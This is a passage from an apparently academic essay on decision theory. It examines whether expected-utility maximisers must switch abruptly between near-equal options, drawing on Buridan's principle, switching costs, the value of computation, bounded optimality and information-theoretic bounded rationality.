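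The problem might remain even if the world moved in discrete steps. In *A new explanation of the glitch phenomenon*, Anderson and Gouda (1991) found that, under very mild restrictions, a perfect arbiter is impossible even in a discrete model of asynchronous circuits, which have no common clock. This contradicted a long-standing conjecture that continuity caused the problem.

No experiment can show that a decision would take an unbounded time, because every experiment ends. Lamport compares the principle to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, which measurements can confirm only approximately. In practice, a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. He reports that an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond can hang for milliseconds when connected to a test circuit designed to find points of indecision.

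### What an embedded agent can do instead

MacIver (2018) applies this reasoning to preferences in *Physical and Topological Limitations to Rational Choice*. He considers an agent that must say which of any two gambles it prefers, or that it is indifferent. The agent can make only finitely many observations, each of limited precision, so it must give the same answer for any pair of gambles as for all pairs close enough to it. The answer therefore cannot change as one pair gradually turns into another. Every pair can gradually turn into a pair of identical gambles, about which the agent is indifferent, so it must be indifferent between all gambles.

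That conclusion assumes that the agent always finishes deciding. An agent that can observe for as long as it needs could report every strict preference correctly, but it would never stop when the gambles were exactly equal. MacIver accepts that the problem disappears if the agent knows it will never face a tie, though the precision it needs still grows without limit as the gambles get closer to equal.

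MacIver argues that even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would not solve the problem. Suppose the probability of winning each of two gambles is a decimal whose digits are 0 while a certain computer program runs and 1 after it stops, with a different program for each gamble. To rank the gambles, the agent must know which program stops first, or that neither ever will. No method can work this out for every pair of programs.

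An embedded agent can therefore only approximate the maximiser's jump from B to A. It can delay, as the driver does in front of the tree, with no limit on how long the decision may take. It can choose at random near the threshold, so that the probability of picking A rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its credence increases. MacIver prefers this model, and other writers have proposed similar ones for different reasons. It can also act in an intermediate way, such as dividing its effort between the projects. *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely* (Mitchell, 1996) lists similar compromises for arbiter circuits, which either need synchronised requests, may let two users in at once, or may hang indefinitely.

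People are physical mechanisms too, so if the principle is right, nobody can be certain of deciding within five seconds, or even five years. The same is true of the decisions involved in walking, driving and understanding speech, as well as dramatic choices. A person who fails to act in time might be blameless if she had no sure way to prevent her indecision, although one could still hold that her omission was wrong. The proof does not establish how often such failures happen, and the rate could be one decision in a thousand or one in a trillion. Lamport suspects that indecision causes some serious road accidents, but he treats the question as open.

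The principle supports the claim that an embedded agent cannot follow every reversal, but only just. It is physically possible for an agent to switch everything quickly from B to A when its credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The exact rule fails only in a band around 1/2 that can be extremely narrow. At p = 0.50001, choosing the wrong project loses only 0.0002 units of expected utility, whereas failing to choose before both opportunities have gone loses about 5. A defender of maximisation can therefore keep the standard and treat the principle as a limit on how accurately any agent can meet it.

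The claim that jumping is unwise needs separate support, and it would apply even to an agent that could jump perfectly. Robot engineers face both problems. *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (2025) rejects a single switching point between two steering controllers because arbitrarily small noise could disrupt the switching. Instead, the robot switches to its path-following controller within one distance of the path and switches back only beyond a larger distance. The gap prevents small disturbances from switching the robot back and forth. Buridan's principle still applies, since each distance is a sharp threshold on a continuous quantity.

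## The defence of maximisation

Even if Buridan's principle does not refute the standard, defenders of maximisation still have to answer the charge that an embedded agent does worse by following the reversals the standard prescribes. They first explain what the standard requires of an agent, then consider how much an agent can lose by a reversal and how often a sensible maximiser would make one.

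### A standard for acts, not a recipe for thinking

Schwarz defends maximisation by arguing that it concerns which act an agent chooses and leaves open how she comes to choose it. Someone walking back to a shop for soap could at any moment turn round, start running, check her shoelaces or hum the national anthem, and some of these options would make a great difference in the long run. Critics sometimes take maximisation to require her to compare them all at every step, which nobody could do. Schwarz replies that if walking on is her best option by her own credences and utilities, she complies by walking on, whatever she is thinking.

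Calculating is itself an act, and it can delay or disrupt what an agent is doing. Suppose she can turn left, turn right, or sit down to work out which is better and then do that. If her credences and utilities already make turning left the better choice, calculating first only delays it, so maximising expected utility means turning left without calculating. Schwarz's other example is a musician in the middle of a performance, who would probably ruin it by computing the expected utility of every possible next note.

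This leaves the question of how anyone finds the best act without calculating. Schwarz's ideal agent has no such problem, because it is already certain of everything that its evidence entails. Real people need methods that take little calculation, and he suggests that their desires can make such methods reliable. Someone who values obeying orders has little to work out once she has received one. Habits and intentions motivate people in a similar way. Once a person has decided to go to the shop, she attaches some negative value to dropping the plan, so carrying on is her best act until she learns something surprising or her basic values change. Schwarz adds that this holds even if she made a mistake when she first decided. On his account, people who maximise expected utility can be expected to rely on habits and plans.

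Critics can begin with Schwarz's concession, in the same chapter, that agents with limited cognitive resources apparently could not conform to the model. Schwarz imagines an offer of £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Like Savage's bet on a digit of π, this offer has a best response ("181 and 457") that almost nobody could find in time. Someone who fails to give it has not followed the wrong procedure, because she had no way of finding the act that the standard picks out.

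Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, argues that the standard is wrong even for easy choices. In his example, David is buying a can of chickpeas from a full shelf. One can is slightly easier to reach, another has a tiny dent, and a third has a faded label that suggests it is older. Each difference very slightly changes the expected utility of taking that can, so exact ties almost never occur and strict maximisation will nearly always permit only one can. Yet David may obviously take any undamaged can within reach, and he knows this. The effort of finding the best one would outweigh any gain, so a shopper who tried to maximise would predictably do worse.

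Defenders can reply that David's time is one of the things he cares about, so grabbing the nearest can probably does maximise his expected utility. This accounts for the time spent searching, but not for whether he is permitted to choose a slightly worse can. If a neighbouring can was better by one part in a million and just as easy to reach, David made a mistake by the maximiser's standard. A defender has to say that the mistake was real but almost unimportant, while Weatherson thinks it was not a mistake.

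He supports this with a thought experiment from the economist John Conlisk. Expected-utility theory already allows for human ignorance, because it defines the best act by what the agent knows instead of by what would in fact turn out best. Conlisk imagines Martian economists whose models allow for limited reasoning but not for ignorance. Their agents know every observable fact but cannot always work out what follows from those facts. A traveller might know the distance between every pair of towns on her list without knowing the shortest route through all of them. The Martians would regard allowing for ignorance as an untidy addition to a good theory. Weatherson sees no principled reason to allow for one limit and not the other, and concludes that a standard of rational choice should allow for both.

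Weatherson's proposal faces a well-known regress, since deciding how much to deliberate also takes deliberation. He replies that an agent need only act in line with the best solution for someone with its limits, and does not have to work that solution out. This reply relies on the same distinction between a standard and a procedure that Schwarz uses, but in support of a different standard. The distinction defeats the objection that nobody calculates expected utilities, but it gives no reason to prefer the maximiser's standard to one that allows for limited thought.

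### Why only present attitudes count

A critic who dislikes reversals seems to want the agent's past to have some authority over its present choice. Many defenders of maximisation deny that it could. They distinguish synchronic requirements, which concern how an agent should be at a single time, from diachronic ones, which concern how it should be across time. According to *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, a diachronic requirement is fundamental when someone can violate it without violating any synchronic requirement. For example, a rule against changing one's mind too often would be fundamental if an agent could break it while being perfectly rational at every moment.

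Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that no fundamental requirements of this kind exist. He defends two claims about what attitudes an agent ought to have:

- Synchronicity: what attitudes you ought to have at a time does not depend directly on your attitudes at other times.
- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

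One of Hedden's arguments starts from the idea that being rational means believing and behaving sensibly given your perspective on the world. Your perspective consists of your present mental state, so earlier states matter only through the traces they have left in it. In another argument, a machine destroys a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks we can tell from each duplicate's evidence what she ought to believe, without settling that dispute.

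The obvious counterexample is someone fickle like Hedden's Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything in between. Frank seems irrational, but a lecture hall full of physicists with the same range of views does not. Hedden attributes the difference to evidence, since the physicists presumably have different evidence while Frank's stays the same all day. He holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief, so Frank must be wrong most of the time. An agent that always believes what its evidence supports will have fairly steady beliefs if its evidence is fairly steady, even without a rule that requires steadiness.

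That paper is about belief, but Hedden applies the approach to action elsewhere. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses Carrie, who wants a degree but has no settled wish about what to study. Hedden finds the fault within a single moment, because her unsettled wish about what to study does not fit her present desire to complete a degree. He does not blame her failure to keep any one wish for long enough, though that is the natural explanation. He also holds that "ought" applies primarily to decisions made at an instant, because a sequence of acts needs the cooperation of the agent's later selves, whom the agent does not now control.

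In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni suspects that people overrate what their intentions can do, since someone who could still decide otherwise does not get the benefits of a real commitment. Defenders of maximisation can use this view against critics who appeal to an agent's earlier decisions.

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) accepts Hedden's appeal to perspective and his conclusion about attitudes at a time, but denies that they rule out requirements across time. Zeno argued that an arrow never moves because there is no instant at which it moves. Podgorski finds the same error in the step from "what is rational at each instant depends only on that instant" to "rationality depends only on instants". Nobody can break a police officer's order "Don't move!" at a single instant, but people can break it over a period of time.

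Podgorski suggests that some requirements apply to processes such as reasoning, which take time and whose parts cause one another. A person whose beliefs changed in just the right way because lightning kept striking her head would not have reasoned well. He also notes that finite agents need at least some time to respond to evidence. This matters especially for embedded agents, which never take in evidence and adjust every attitude in the same instant. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden replies that Podgorski's cases are unconvincing, but allows that there might be requirements on reasoning, provided that they derive from synchronic ones.

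Podgorski's argument allows for a rule against frequent reversals but doesn't show that there is one. Hedden explains why rational beliefs are steady by pointing out that a little evidence usually changes a credence only a little, but nothing similar holds for actions, as the two projects show. To defend a reversal, maximisers therefore need an argument about what the agent loses by it, even when the agent's beliefs are as steady as Hedden could want.

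### How much is at stake when an agent reverses

The best act changes at the point where the two leading options are equally good, and near that point it matters little which of them the agent takes. Defenders can put an exact limit on how much. Suppose that an agent's credences ought to be p but it acts on slightly different credences q. Let a be the best act by p and b the best act by q, and write EU(a, p) for the expected utility of a by credences p. By the lights of p, choosing b instead of a loses

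EU(a, p) − EU(b, p) = [EU(a, p) − EU(a, q)] + [EU(a, q) − EU(b, q)] + [EU(b, q) − EU(b, p)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because b is the best act by q. The other two brackets each measure how much the expected utility of one fixed act changes when the credences change. That depends on how far apart p and q are. Their total variation distance, d(p, q), is half the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the two credences, which is also the total amount of probability that one would have to move between states to turn one into the other. If all utilities lie in a range of width M, moving that much probability cannot change the expected utility of an act by more than M × d(p, q). Adding the two brackets gives

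loss ≤ 2M × d(p, q)

In the two-project example utilities run from 0 to 10, so M is 10. Suppose the agent's credence in s should be 0.51 but it acts on 0.49. The distance is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02, and the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.4. The loss is only 0.2, since the agent chooses B, worth 4.9, over A, worth 5.1. The loss is below the bound because B looked better than A by 0.2 on the mistaken credences, which makes the middle bracket −0.2. If the agent's credence should be 0.52 but it acts on 0.5 and breaks the tie in favour of B, the bound is still 0.4 and the agent loses the full 0.4. So no smaller multiple of M × d(p, q) would bound the loss in every case.

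This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the sharp reversal that something valuable must be at risk. Small errors in a maximiser's credences can greatly change its acts but have little effect on their value, measured by the correct credences. But the same bound applies to an agent that ignores the change from 0.49 to 0.51 and stays with B, which also loses only 0.2. When two options are this close, the expected-utility formula gives little reason either to switch or to avoid switching, and other considerations can easily outweigh it.

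The bound also grows with M. Suppose a safe option yields a utility of 5, while a gamble yields a billion if some unlikely state r holds and nothing otherwise. At a credence in r of one in a billion, the gamble has an expected utility of 1. At one in a hundred million, it has an expected utility of 10. An agent that acts on the first credence when it should have adopted the second loses 5 in expected utility. This is 25 times the loss in the two-project example, although the agent's credence was wrong by only nine parts in a billion. The bound in this case is 18. If utilities have no upper limit, there is no bound. Embedded agents are unlikely to get their credences right to the ninth decimal place, so a defender who relies on the bound has to exclude such gambles or handle them some other way.

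A related weakness affects the argument that maximisation gives good results in the long run. *Why MEU?*, another chapter of Schwarz's textbook, begins with a bet that costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. Someone who takes the bet many times will almost certainly gain an average of about £0.10 per bet. The argument extends to a series of different decisions if their states are independent and the probabilities and utilities are "not too extreme". Schwarz then considers a startup with a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and an 80% chance of paying back nothing. An investor who receives a fresh £100,000 each year for ten years, and puts each sum into a new startup of this kind, has about an 89% chance of ending up with at least the £1,000,000 she would have had by saving the money without interest.

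The case is different for an investor who puts everything she owns into each startup in turn. Her expected wealth doubles every round, so after ten rounds it is about a thousand times her starting wealth. All of that expected wealth comes from the roughly one-in-ten-million chance that every startup succeeds, and otherwise she is bankrupt. If her utility were proportional to money, maximisation would require her to do this. An investor whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would never stake everything, but then the defence depends on her having the right utility function.

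The bound has another limitation, which does not depend on large payoffs. It measures the loss using the credences p, on the assumption that the agent should have those credences. But an agent whose credence moves from 0.49 to 0.51 may be responding to noise. If a careful look at all its evidence would support a credence of 0.3, then A is worth 3 and B is worth 7, so choosing A loses 4. The change from yesterday's credence to today's can be small even when both are far from the credence that the evidence supports. The bound also leaves out the resources the agent uses each time it changes projects.

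### Steadiness from switching costs

A maximiser can take the loss from switching into account. Suppose that changing projects reduces its utility by 1 unit and that it looks only one period ahead. If it is working on A, staying has an expected utility of 10p and switching has 10(1 − p) − 1, so it should stay as long as p is at least 0.45. If it is working on B, by the same calculation, it should stay until p rises above 0.55. Between 0.45 and 0.55, the agent keeps whichever project it already has. If its credence moved from 0.51 to 0.49, up to 0.53 and back to 0.48, it would never switch, whereas an agent that lost nothing by switching would change projects three times.

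This steadiness is compatible with Hedden's view. Two agents with the same credence in s may work on different projects because they now face different costs.

The width of the band depends on how long the agent expects its choice to matter. If the projects pay out in each of the next ten periods and the agent expects to learn nothing more, a single payment of 1 buys ten periods of the better project. The agent should then leave A as soon as p falls below 0.495. Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 why longer horizons often do not make a maximiser this quick to switch.

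Dixit studied a firm that can pay to enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. He found that the firm should wait for a higher price before entering, and accept a lower price before leaving, than the textbook rule recommended. That rule was to enter once the price covered running costs plus interest on the cost of entry, and to leave once the price fell below running costs by more than the interest on the cost of exit. Waiting lets the firm see how the price moves before it acts. If it enters and the price then falls, it cannot recover the cost of entry, and if it leaves and the price then recovers, it may have to pay to enter again. In Dixit's calculations, the gap between the entry and exit prices was substantial even when the costs of entry and exit were small.

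The same thing happens in the two-project example if the agent expects to learn after the first period whether s holds. It will then work on the right project whatever it does now, so its current choice affects only the first period's payoff and the switching costs. If an agent on A stays, it expects a payoff of 10p now and a switching cost of 1 − p later. If it moves to B, it expects a payoff of 10(1 − p) now, minus a switching cost of 1, and a further switching cost of p later. Staying is better if 10p − (1 − p) > 10(1 − p) − 1 − p, which means p > 10/22, or about 0.455.

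| What the agent faces | Keeps its current project while p is between |
|---|---|
| No switching cost | 0.5 and 0.5 (a tie) |
| Cost of 1, one period | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Cost of 1, ten periods, nothing more to learn | 0.495 and 0.505 |
| Cost of 1, ten periods, truth about s known after the first | 0.455 and 0.545 |

The prospect of learning the truth makes the ten-period band about nine times wider. This largely answers the practical complaint, because conflicting evidence keeps a credence near 1/2, and an agent who has conflicting evidence often has reason to expect more of it.

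Critics can point out that the reversal has only moved to a different value of p. An agent on A still puts all its effort into A at p = 0.451 and all of it into B at p = 0.449, as one would expect from Berge's theorem. But once it has switched to B, it will not go back until p reaches 0.55, so small fluctuations in p can no longer make it switch back and forth. This answers the complaint about wasted effort, but not the objection that a small change in belief should never produce a large change in action.

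The agent's steadiness also depends on how accurately it estimates the cost of switching. Suppose that switching costs 1 but the agent thinks it costs 0.1. At p = 0.48 it will leave A for B to gain 0.4 in the next period, and will end up 0.6 worse off than if it had stayed. People and organisations may well underestimate such costs, because the time spent relearning a task or winning back a colleague's trust isn't billed. An agent with a fixed habit of finishing what it starts would avoid the loss without estimating the cost.

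Waiting is even harder to value. *Why MEU?* contrasts a myopic agent, which treats each choice as if it were the last, with a sophisticated one, which takes its predicted later choices into account. A moment-by-moment maximiser can be sophisticated, because its current beliefs include expectations about its own future choices. But it then has to consider what it might learn at each later stage, what it would do in response, and how its present choice would affect the result. The ten-period example was easy only because the agent was going to learn everything at once. A defender can repeat that the agent need not do the calculation as long as it acts as if it had. But the agent still needs a margin of about the right size, and the obvious source is a habit, a plan or a default.

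Schwarz's suggestion that people attach negative value to dropping a plan produces a band without any such calculation. It also changes the defence. The loss of 1 from switching was a fact about the projects, which the agent could get right or wrong, whereas a dislike of abandoning plans is an addition to the agent's utilities. With enough such additions, almost any steady agent would count as a maximiser, and whether the theory would then have any content is a separate dispute. When changing course does lose value, a maximiser that accounts for the loss correctly and a critic who recommends inertia may well agree on what to do. They disagree when changing course loses nothing and the agent does not mind doing it. At p = 0.49, the maximiser then leaves A to gain an expected 0.2, while the critic recommends staying.

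## Treating computation as a cost

Before a maximiser can leave project A for a gain of 0.2, it has to notice that its credence has fallen below 1/2. That means reading the latest evidence, updating its credence and comparing the projects again. If this work lowers its utility by more than 0.2, the agent would have done better not to check. Several theorists have built on this idea by keeping the expected-utility formula but counting the utility lost to thinking.

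### Type II rationality and the value of a computation

The statistician I. J. Good named this idea Type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). He called ordinary maximisation Type I rationality. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the method behind Type II rationality to 1968, when J. E. Matheson adapted Ronald Howard's theory for valuing outside information and Good independently proposed the same approach for controlling a chess program's search. Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the method into a general theory of metareasoning (reasoning about reasoning), which they used in a program that played Othello.

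The main quantity in this theory is the value of a computation c:

VOC(c) = E[expected utility of the best act after c] − expected utility of the best act now − cost of c

The first term is an average over the results that the agent thinks c might have. Thinking has a positive value only if it might change what the agent does, and the expected improvement is greater than the cost of thinking. If thinking were free, its value could never be negative, because the agent could always ignore the result. Good published a proof of this for free information in 1967. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* calls the principle Bayesian lore, and reports that the usual reply to apparent counterexamples is that learning had a hidden cost.

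The definition assumes that an agent can be uncertain about something it could work out, such as Savage's remote digit of π. The classical theory does not allow this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Good got round the problem by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds it, since one can be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, instead lets the agent give positive credence to contradictory states. Computation then rules out those states by revealing the contradictions. In his example, a person can take either $100 or a prize that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. If his credence that the number is prime is 1/2, both options have an expected value of $100. If he could test the number first, he would get $100 or $200 with equal probability, so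 the test is worth up to $50 to him.

### Fredkin's paradox

Suppose that an agent's credence in s is 0.51, so that A looks better than B by 0.2, and that it has some data about s which it has not yet analysed. It expects the analysis to leave its credence somewhere around 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each change of 0.01 in its credence changes the difference between the projects by 0.2. The difference that the analysis will reveal therefore has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. If it follows a normal distribution, the analysis is worth

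σφ(δ/σ) − δΦ(−δ/σ)

before subtracting its cost. Here δ is the estimated difference, σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −x. With δ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the result is 0.391 − 0.2 × 0.421, or about 0.31. There is a 42% chance that B will turn out to be better, and when it does, it will be better by 0.73 on average.

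If the data could move the agent's credence by only about 0.005, σ would be 0.1 and the analysis would be worth less than 0.001. B would have only a 2% chance of turning out better, and if it did, the difference would probably be very small.

| Estimated difference | Value of settling it, standard deviation 1 | Value of settling it, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.0008 |
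| 1 | 0.08 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.008 | almost 0 |

These figures help with Fredkin's paradox, that choices are hardest where they matter least. Two options can look equal because the agent knows they are alike, or because it knows little about either. A shopper who knows that two cans of chickpeas are alike should just take one. Two little-tested medical treatments may look equal only because the patient knows little about them, which is a good reason to think hard about the choice. For a given amount of uncertainty, further thought is worth most when the estimates are exactly equal.

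The two-project example is itself a near-tie between very different options. If the agent at p = 0.49 could work out for certain whether s holds, it would get 10 instead of an expected 5.1, so the answer is worth 4.9. A defender of maximisation can rightly say that acting on 0.51 instead of 0.49 makes little difference to expected utility, but finding out more may still make a large difference.

Part of the paradox remains, because a smaller true difference takes longer to detect. If an agent compares options by running noisy simulations, it needs about four times as many to detect a difference half as large. Sometimes the search will cost more than it could gain. Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each computation costs 0.01, the agent in the example should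 perform at most 31 on average when the standard deviation is 1. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the limit is 0.08, so the agent should not compute at all.

The computation an optimal agent does for a particular choice can nevertheless cost more than the choice was worth. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers these equally likely. Suppose that a success is worth 1 and that simulating the uncertain option costs 0.005. The agent should keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. After two simulations, the probability of a tie is 4/9. (The paper gives 1/3, which does not fit its own success rates.) After a tie, the agent faces the same decision as at the start, so it should continue.

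At the outset, knowing the true success rate would have been worth about 0.083 to the agent. Yet about one time in 1,500, the agent is still undecided after 18 simulations, which have reduced its utility by 0.09, more than that knowledge would have been worth. It made no mistake at any stage, because whether the next simulation is worth running doesn't depend on the utility already lost.

Finding the best sequence of computations is usually too hard in practice. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, which is to value each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. Hay and colleagues show that an agent using this "myopic" rule tends to stop computing too early. In their example, when successes lead by one, one more simulation can at worst produce a tie. It cannot make the other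 option strictly better, so it has no value under the rule, even though two more simulations might change the agent's choice.

### The regress objection

The regress that Weatherson's proposal faced arises here too, because estimating the value of a computation takes computation. If an agent chooses acts imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort, it is odd to assume that it chooses perfectly how much to think. Economists including Lipman and Conlisk have taken this seriously as an objection to treating deliberation as a cost.

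Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. At first, her options are amounts to save. But she could deliberate before saving, so ways of deliberating are also options. She could think about which way of deliberating to use, so ways of doing that are options too, and so on. It becomes unclear which decision problem she faces, or whether any act is the rational one.

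Lipman replies that the list can be completed. He starts with the agent's acts, adds every way of reducing its uncertainty about them, then every way of reducing its uncertainty about those, and continues past any finite number of steps. He proves that the process reaches a point where another step adds nothing. The agent then chooses whatever on the completed list seems best to it. Only the theorist goes through the sequence, so the agent need not think infinitely many thoughts.

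The proof removes the apparent inconsistency but gives little guidance. It does not show how to construct the list, and it takes as given how good each option seems to the agent before deliberation. Thorstad adds that the longer the list, the less it resembles any problem a person with limited time faces.

A simpler reply is that an agent can follow a fixed rule, such as "compare three options and take the best", without asking whether the rule is ideal. This ends deliberation, but someone still has to show that the rule is a good one. Jon Elster suggested that the rule should be to satisfice. Thorstad objects that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level and a search order, and can deliberate about both. An act chosen without deliberation also may not be good enough.

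Experience can provide some of that support. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats reasoning as a series of choices about which computation to perform, given the agent's current beliefs and the resources each computation uses. An agent can then learn which computations tend to be worthwhile in which situations, much as a chess player learns which positions deserve a long look, instead of working out the value of each computation afresh. What it has learned may lead it to choose badly if its circumstances change.

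### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian answer the regress by changing who does the optimising. They object to Type II rationality because finding the best deliberation for a decision is often harder than the decision itself. A designer, however, does not choose individual deliberations. She chooses a program, which then produces all the agent's thoughts and acts. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

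l* = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of what happens when l runs on M in the set of environments E. No program on a personal computer can always find the best chess move in time. A program that searched every line to the end would lose on the clock. But only finitely many programs fit in the computer's memory, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is one that some program is sure to meet.

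The best program depends on the time available. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce acts worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it knows the deadline, it should run the best rule that will finish in time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, running the two-second rule and then the five-second rule is better than running the seven-second rule alone. The agent then has an act worth 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and an act worth 0.5 if it falls later, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The seven-second rule alone gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

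A designer also has limited time, so the regress is not fully removed. But she does her thinking in advance, and the time it takes is spread over every decision the program will make. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best program may be hard to find. They also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, in sufficiently complex environments, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any rival would on the original machine.

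The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people, using a method they call resource-rational analysis. The researcher describes the problem that some part of the mind solves, proposes which computations the mind can perform and what they cost, and derives the best strategy under those assumptions. She then compares the strategy's predictions with behaviour and revises the assumptions if the predictions fail. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites six studies as evidence that metareasoning can explain how people allocate mental effort. However, a researcher who can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour can make many strategies look optimal, so the explanation is convincing only if she has independent evidence of the costs.

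Herbert Simon and Thorstad disagree about whether a good program makes the acts it produces rational. Simon held that behaviour is rational, in the sense that matters for limited agents, when it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad prefers to judge acts and deliberation separately, each by whether it is the best available. He imagines a satisficer booking a hotel for a conference who insists on a room within five miles and under $150. She passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely acceptable one. On Thorstad's view, she may have chosen sensibly how to decide and still have booked the wrong room.

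A defender of maximisation can accept everything in this section on Thorstad's terms. Suppose the agent on project A sensibly leaves its data unanalysed, and the data would have favoured B. The defender will say that the agent was right not to spend more time thinking, but that it worked on the wrong project, judged by the credences that all its evidence supports. A follower of Simon will say that it made no mistake.

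### Thinking optimally and still jumping

Treating computation as a cost can make an agent change projects less often. Suppose that the agent working on A has a credence of 0.51, that each day's new data would move it up or down by about 0.005, and that analysing the accumulated data costs 0.1 however much there is. Analysing one day's data is worth less than 0.001, so the agent should ignore the data for now. If the daily movements are independent and only one payoff is at stake, the analysis becomes worth its cost after about three weeks. An agent that monitored its credence continuously might have changed projects several times in that period.

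When the agent does analyse the data, it may still switch options abruptly. In Hay and colleagues' model, an agent that stops computing takes the option with the highest estimated utility at that point. If the analysis puts its credence at 0.499, it moves all its effort to B. The penalty for computation affects how often the agent analyses the data, but not how it acts on the result.

The decision to think can also change abruptly. Suppose the agent can work out for certain whether s holds, but doing so lowers its utility by 1. If it thinks first, its expected utility is 10 − 1 = 9. If it acts at once, its expected utility is the larger of 10p and 10(1 − p). So it should think when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise start work immediately. This replaces the jump at 1/2 with jumps at 0.1 and 0.9, so that the agent works on A when p = 0.901 but stops to think when p = 0.899.

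A tiny change in the value of one option can also change which other option an agent should investigate first, even if the agent may never choose the option that changed. Hay and colleagues describe a choice among three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the agent already knows what the third is worth. It can find out the value of either uncertain option for 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, the agent should begin with the first. If the third is worth 1, it should begin with the second, because finding that the second is worth only 0.25 now matters less. The agent would then investigate the first option, and could fall back on the third if the first was bad too. The switch happens at some value of the third option between 0 and 1.

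Even the choice of program can be unstable. Suppose the agent with three decision rules has no deadline but loses a fixed amount for every second it spends thinking. If it loses 0.09 a second, its best rule takes seven seconds and leaves a gain of 0.07. If it loses 0.11 a second, none of the rules is worth running. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that on a very small machine, a slight change in speed or memory can greatly change the best program.

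All these jumps occur for the same reason as the original one, because the agent or its designer still picks the highest value from a list, which now includes computations or programs as well as acts. Adding a fixed penalty for each computation moves the thresholds without smoothing them. A penalty that rises smoothly as the agent's policy moves away from a default can have a different effect.

### Decisions whose options nobody foresaw

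The value of a computation is an average over its possible results, so the agent must be able to list them. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers what happens when it cannot. A decision tree is a diagram of an agent's possible choices and the events that may follow. Hammond calls a tree "enlivened" if it can grow new branches that nobody could have modelled in advance. In one example, an agency plans to deepen a village well and compares the cost of drilling with the value of the extra water. Only afterwards does it realise that the deeper well may lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It must then decide whether to pay for a geological survey, a choice missing from its original analysis.

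No agent can analyse the whole decision tree, so Hammond has the agent cut it short. At each cut, the agent assigns a number estimating how well things will eventually turn out if it gets that far. Chess programs do much the same when they stop searching and score the position reached. The agent maximises expected utility in the shortened tree and acts. It then discards the branches that are no longer possible, uses the effort saved to model the rest in more detail, and maximises again.

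Hammond thinks that satisficing applies better to choosing a model than to choosing an act within one, since the agent has to settle for a model that is good enough to use. But he warns that an agent that ignores the tree's ability to grow ends up "lurching from one model to the next". He proposes that the estimates where the tree is cut off should reflect the chance of surprises, for example by giving a higher value to positions that leave more options open.

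This should prevent some reversals, because an agent that expects surprises is less likely to commit itself to a plan that a surprise would ruin. But it does not make the agent keep to its earlier decisions. Hammond treats every decision as the first in a new tree and specifies what the agent does there without considering its earlier intentions. The values at the cuts are rough guesses that the agent revises at each step. When two branches have nearly equal values, a slight revision can make the agent choose a different one, even if the tree has no new branches.

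## Charging a price for leaving the default

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, proposed a penalty that can smooth a maximiser's thresholds rather than only shift them. Their agent starts with a default policy and incurs a penalty for departing from it, which depends on how much information the change takes. The resulting theory is called information-theoretic bounded rationality.

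### The objective and its solution

Let Q(x) be the default probability of act x, P(x) the probability the agent finally gives it, and U(x) the expected utility of x by the agent's current credences. The agent picks the policy P that maximises

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

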